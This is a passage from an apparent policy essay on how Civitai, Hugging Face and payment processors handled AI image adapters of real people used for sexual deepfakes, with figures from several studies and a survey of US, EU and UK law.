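At the end of 2024, Civitai banned mature or suggestive images of real people but not the models that could make them. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, because an adapter could stay on the site as long as the pictures advertising it were not explicit.

Payment companies then forced Civitai to change its policies. In April 2025, the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money on real-person content and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor, and that users could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency by card from 23 May.

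Civitai had announced the day before, in *Policy Update* (2025), that it was removing all models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the images were innocent. It said it had to do this to continue its talks with "specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

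Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) explains that Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from Civitai's image generator. People who run Stable Diffusion at home can ignore the new policy, as they could the old licence.

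Some deepfake material remained on Civitai after the ban. The site lets users post "bounties", which are paid requests for content. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reported in February 2026, citing MIT Technology Review, that requests for deepfakes and the responses to them were still available.

### Copies on other sites

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and users organized to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 33,804 adapters flagged in January 2025. It would be a smaller share of what Civitai hosted by May if uploads continued at the earlier pace. More copies may exist on other sites or people's computers.

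Hugging Face's written rules were already stricter. They prohibited content published without explicit consent from the people it represents, but none of the real-person models that Hawkins and colleagues examined there mentioned consent. Wagner and Cetinic point out that enforcement depends on user reports and on moderation at a very large scale.

Wang and colleagues measured similar copying after Civitai's April changes. Almost half of the models they dated to April 2025 appeared on a single archive site on 24 April, the day after the new rules. In 2026 the archive still offered access to 997 models that Civitai had removed. These were 12% of the harmful models on the archive and 4% of the whole census, although the abstract gives the 12% as a share of all the harmful models. Neither percentage measures the share of removed models that survived, because the census does not count those that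 disappeared everywhere.

The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere. The 3,820 files it linked to on Hugging Face came from just 424 accounts, so closing a few hundred accounts could disrupt much of that supply.

No good measurement compares supply on Civitai before and after the real-person ban. Wang and colleagues found 451 new harmful models there from April 2025 and 446 from May, and conclude that the April rules had little effect on new uploads. But their count probably leaves out models that Civitai deleted before they searched, and most of May came before the ban. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of such pictures, "at least temporarily". That seems plausible, especially since 404 Media reports in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that a second hosting site restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same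 reason.

Hugging Face also runs image tools on its own servers, so users don't need to download anything. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested its nine most popular editing tools in June 2026. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven undressed an AI-generated woman on request. AI Forensics then set up a decoy tool that recorded requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 requests in a week, of which 73% were sexual. Of those sexual requests, 6.7% concerned a minor.

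Only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited checked their output. This failure is easier to avoid than the survival of copied files, because users could not disable a filter that ran on the company's own servers.

### What developers test before release

Hosting sites would have less to remove if base models were harder to adapt. Black Forest Labs reports an outside safety test of FLUX.2, but not one conducted after fine-tuning. This matters because people often fine-tune the company's models to depict real people. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when the first FLUX models came out. By December, 44% of the FLUX LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the site depicted real people.

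Base models produce a good deal of harmful content even without an adapter. Wang and colleagues gave harmful prompts to 170 of the models in their census and to the 18 base models behind them, and had a vision-language model rate the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The base models averaged 3.07, while the specialized models averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they advertised, or 3.49 with their trigger words. These figures suggest that deleting explicit adapters only modestly reduces the harmful content users can generate. Deleting an adapter trained on a private person has a larger effect, since the base model has probably never learned that face.

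### Which laws reach an adapter

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the images themselves. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), for example, commits the subscription site to removing them within 48 hours and taking reasonable steps against copies and new uploads. A victim could use the Act against an explicit sample image on an adapter's page, but probably not against the adapter, because it is not an image.

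The DEFIANCE Act, which the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue over such pictures.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that a directive on violence against women will make sexual deepfakes a crime throughout the Union from 2027. The offence it quotes consists of producing or altering such material and then making it publicly accessible, so it would not cover somebody who keeps the picture private. It is unclear whether an adapter made from ordinary portraits counts as illegal content, since the file contains no intimate picture and has lawful uses.

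The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the tools. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December. The bans should affect companies that offer undressing apps. They may not cover a site that only stores adapters, because the Act mainly regulates AI systems and an adapter does nothing without its base model.

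UK law comes closest to banning adapter files themselves, but only those made for child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate such images. This would cover an adapter trained for that purpose but not one trained on an adult's portraits. For adults, the Online Safety Act covers sharing sexual deepfakes, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating them. Regulation has also affected at least one host, Civitai, which has not been normally accessible from the UK since July 2025.

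### Consent, parody and the power of payment companies

The best argument for removal is that a few people make the adapters and many use them. The celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each, or 5,300 per uploader. Most of the bounties studied in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) asked for a LoRA, a type of reusable adapter, and Biometric Update reports that 86% of the deepfake requests did. Deleting one adapter can therefore prevent far more pictures than deleting one picture. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest banning prolific uploaders.

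A complete ban also removes adapters that harm nobody. An actor may want fans to make pictures of her, and a cartoonist may want to satirize a president. Civitai's ban makes no exception for harmless pictures. Hugging Face's rule allows content with consent, and Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. This would help the actor, though she would have to prove her identity, but not the cartoonist, because politicians rarely consent to being mocked.

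Removing real-person adapters limits parody only slightly. Finished cartoons stay online, and cartoonists can still train an adapter privately or upload a photograph to an image-editing tool. A site could exempt adapters of politicians, but the same file can produce both parody and sexual deepfakes, and women in politics are obvious targets for the deepfakes. Because satirists can easily manage without public adapters, a ban on hosting adapters of real people without their consent seems justified.

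It also matters who imposes the ban. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how payment companies have marginalized other lawful sexual content, including games. These companies acted against Civitai faster than lawmakers did, but they aren't accountable to the people depicted or the people whose work disappears. A legal duty to remove a real-person adapter at the depicted person's request would give both sides a rule they could invoke, and it would apply to every host within the law's reach, including those that don't take card payments.
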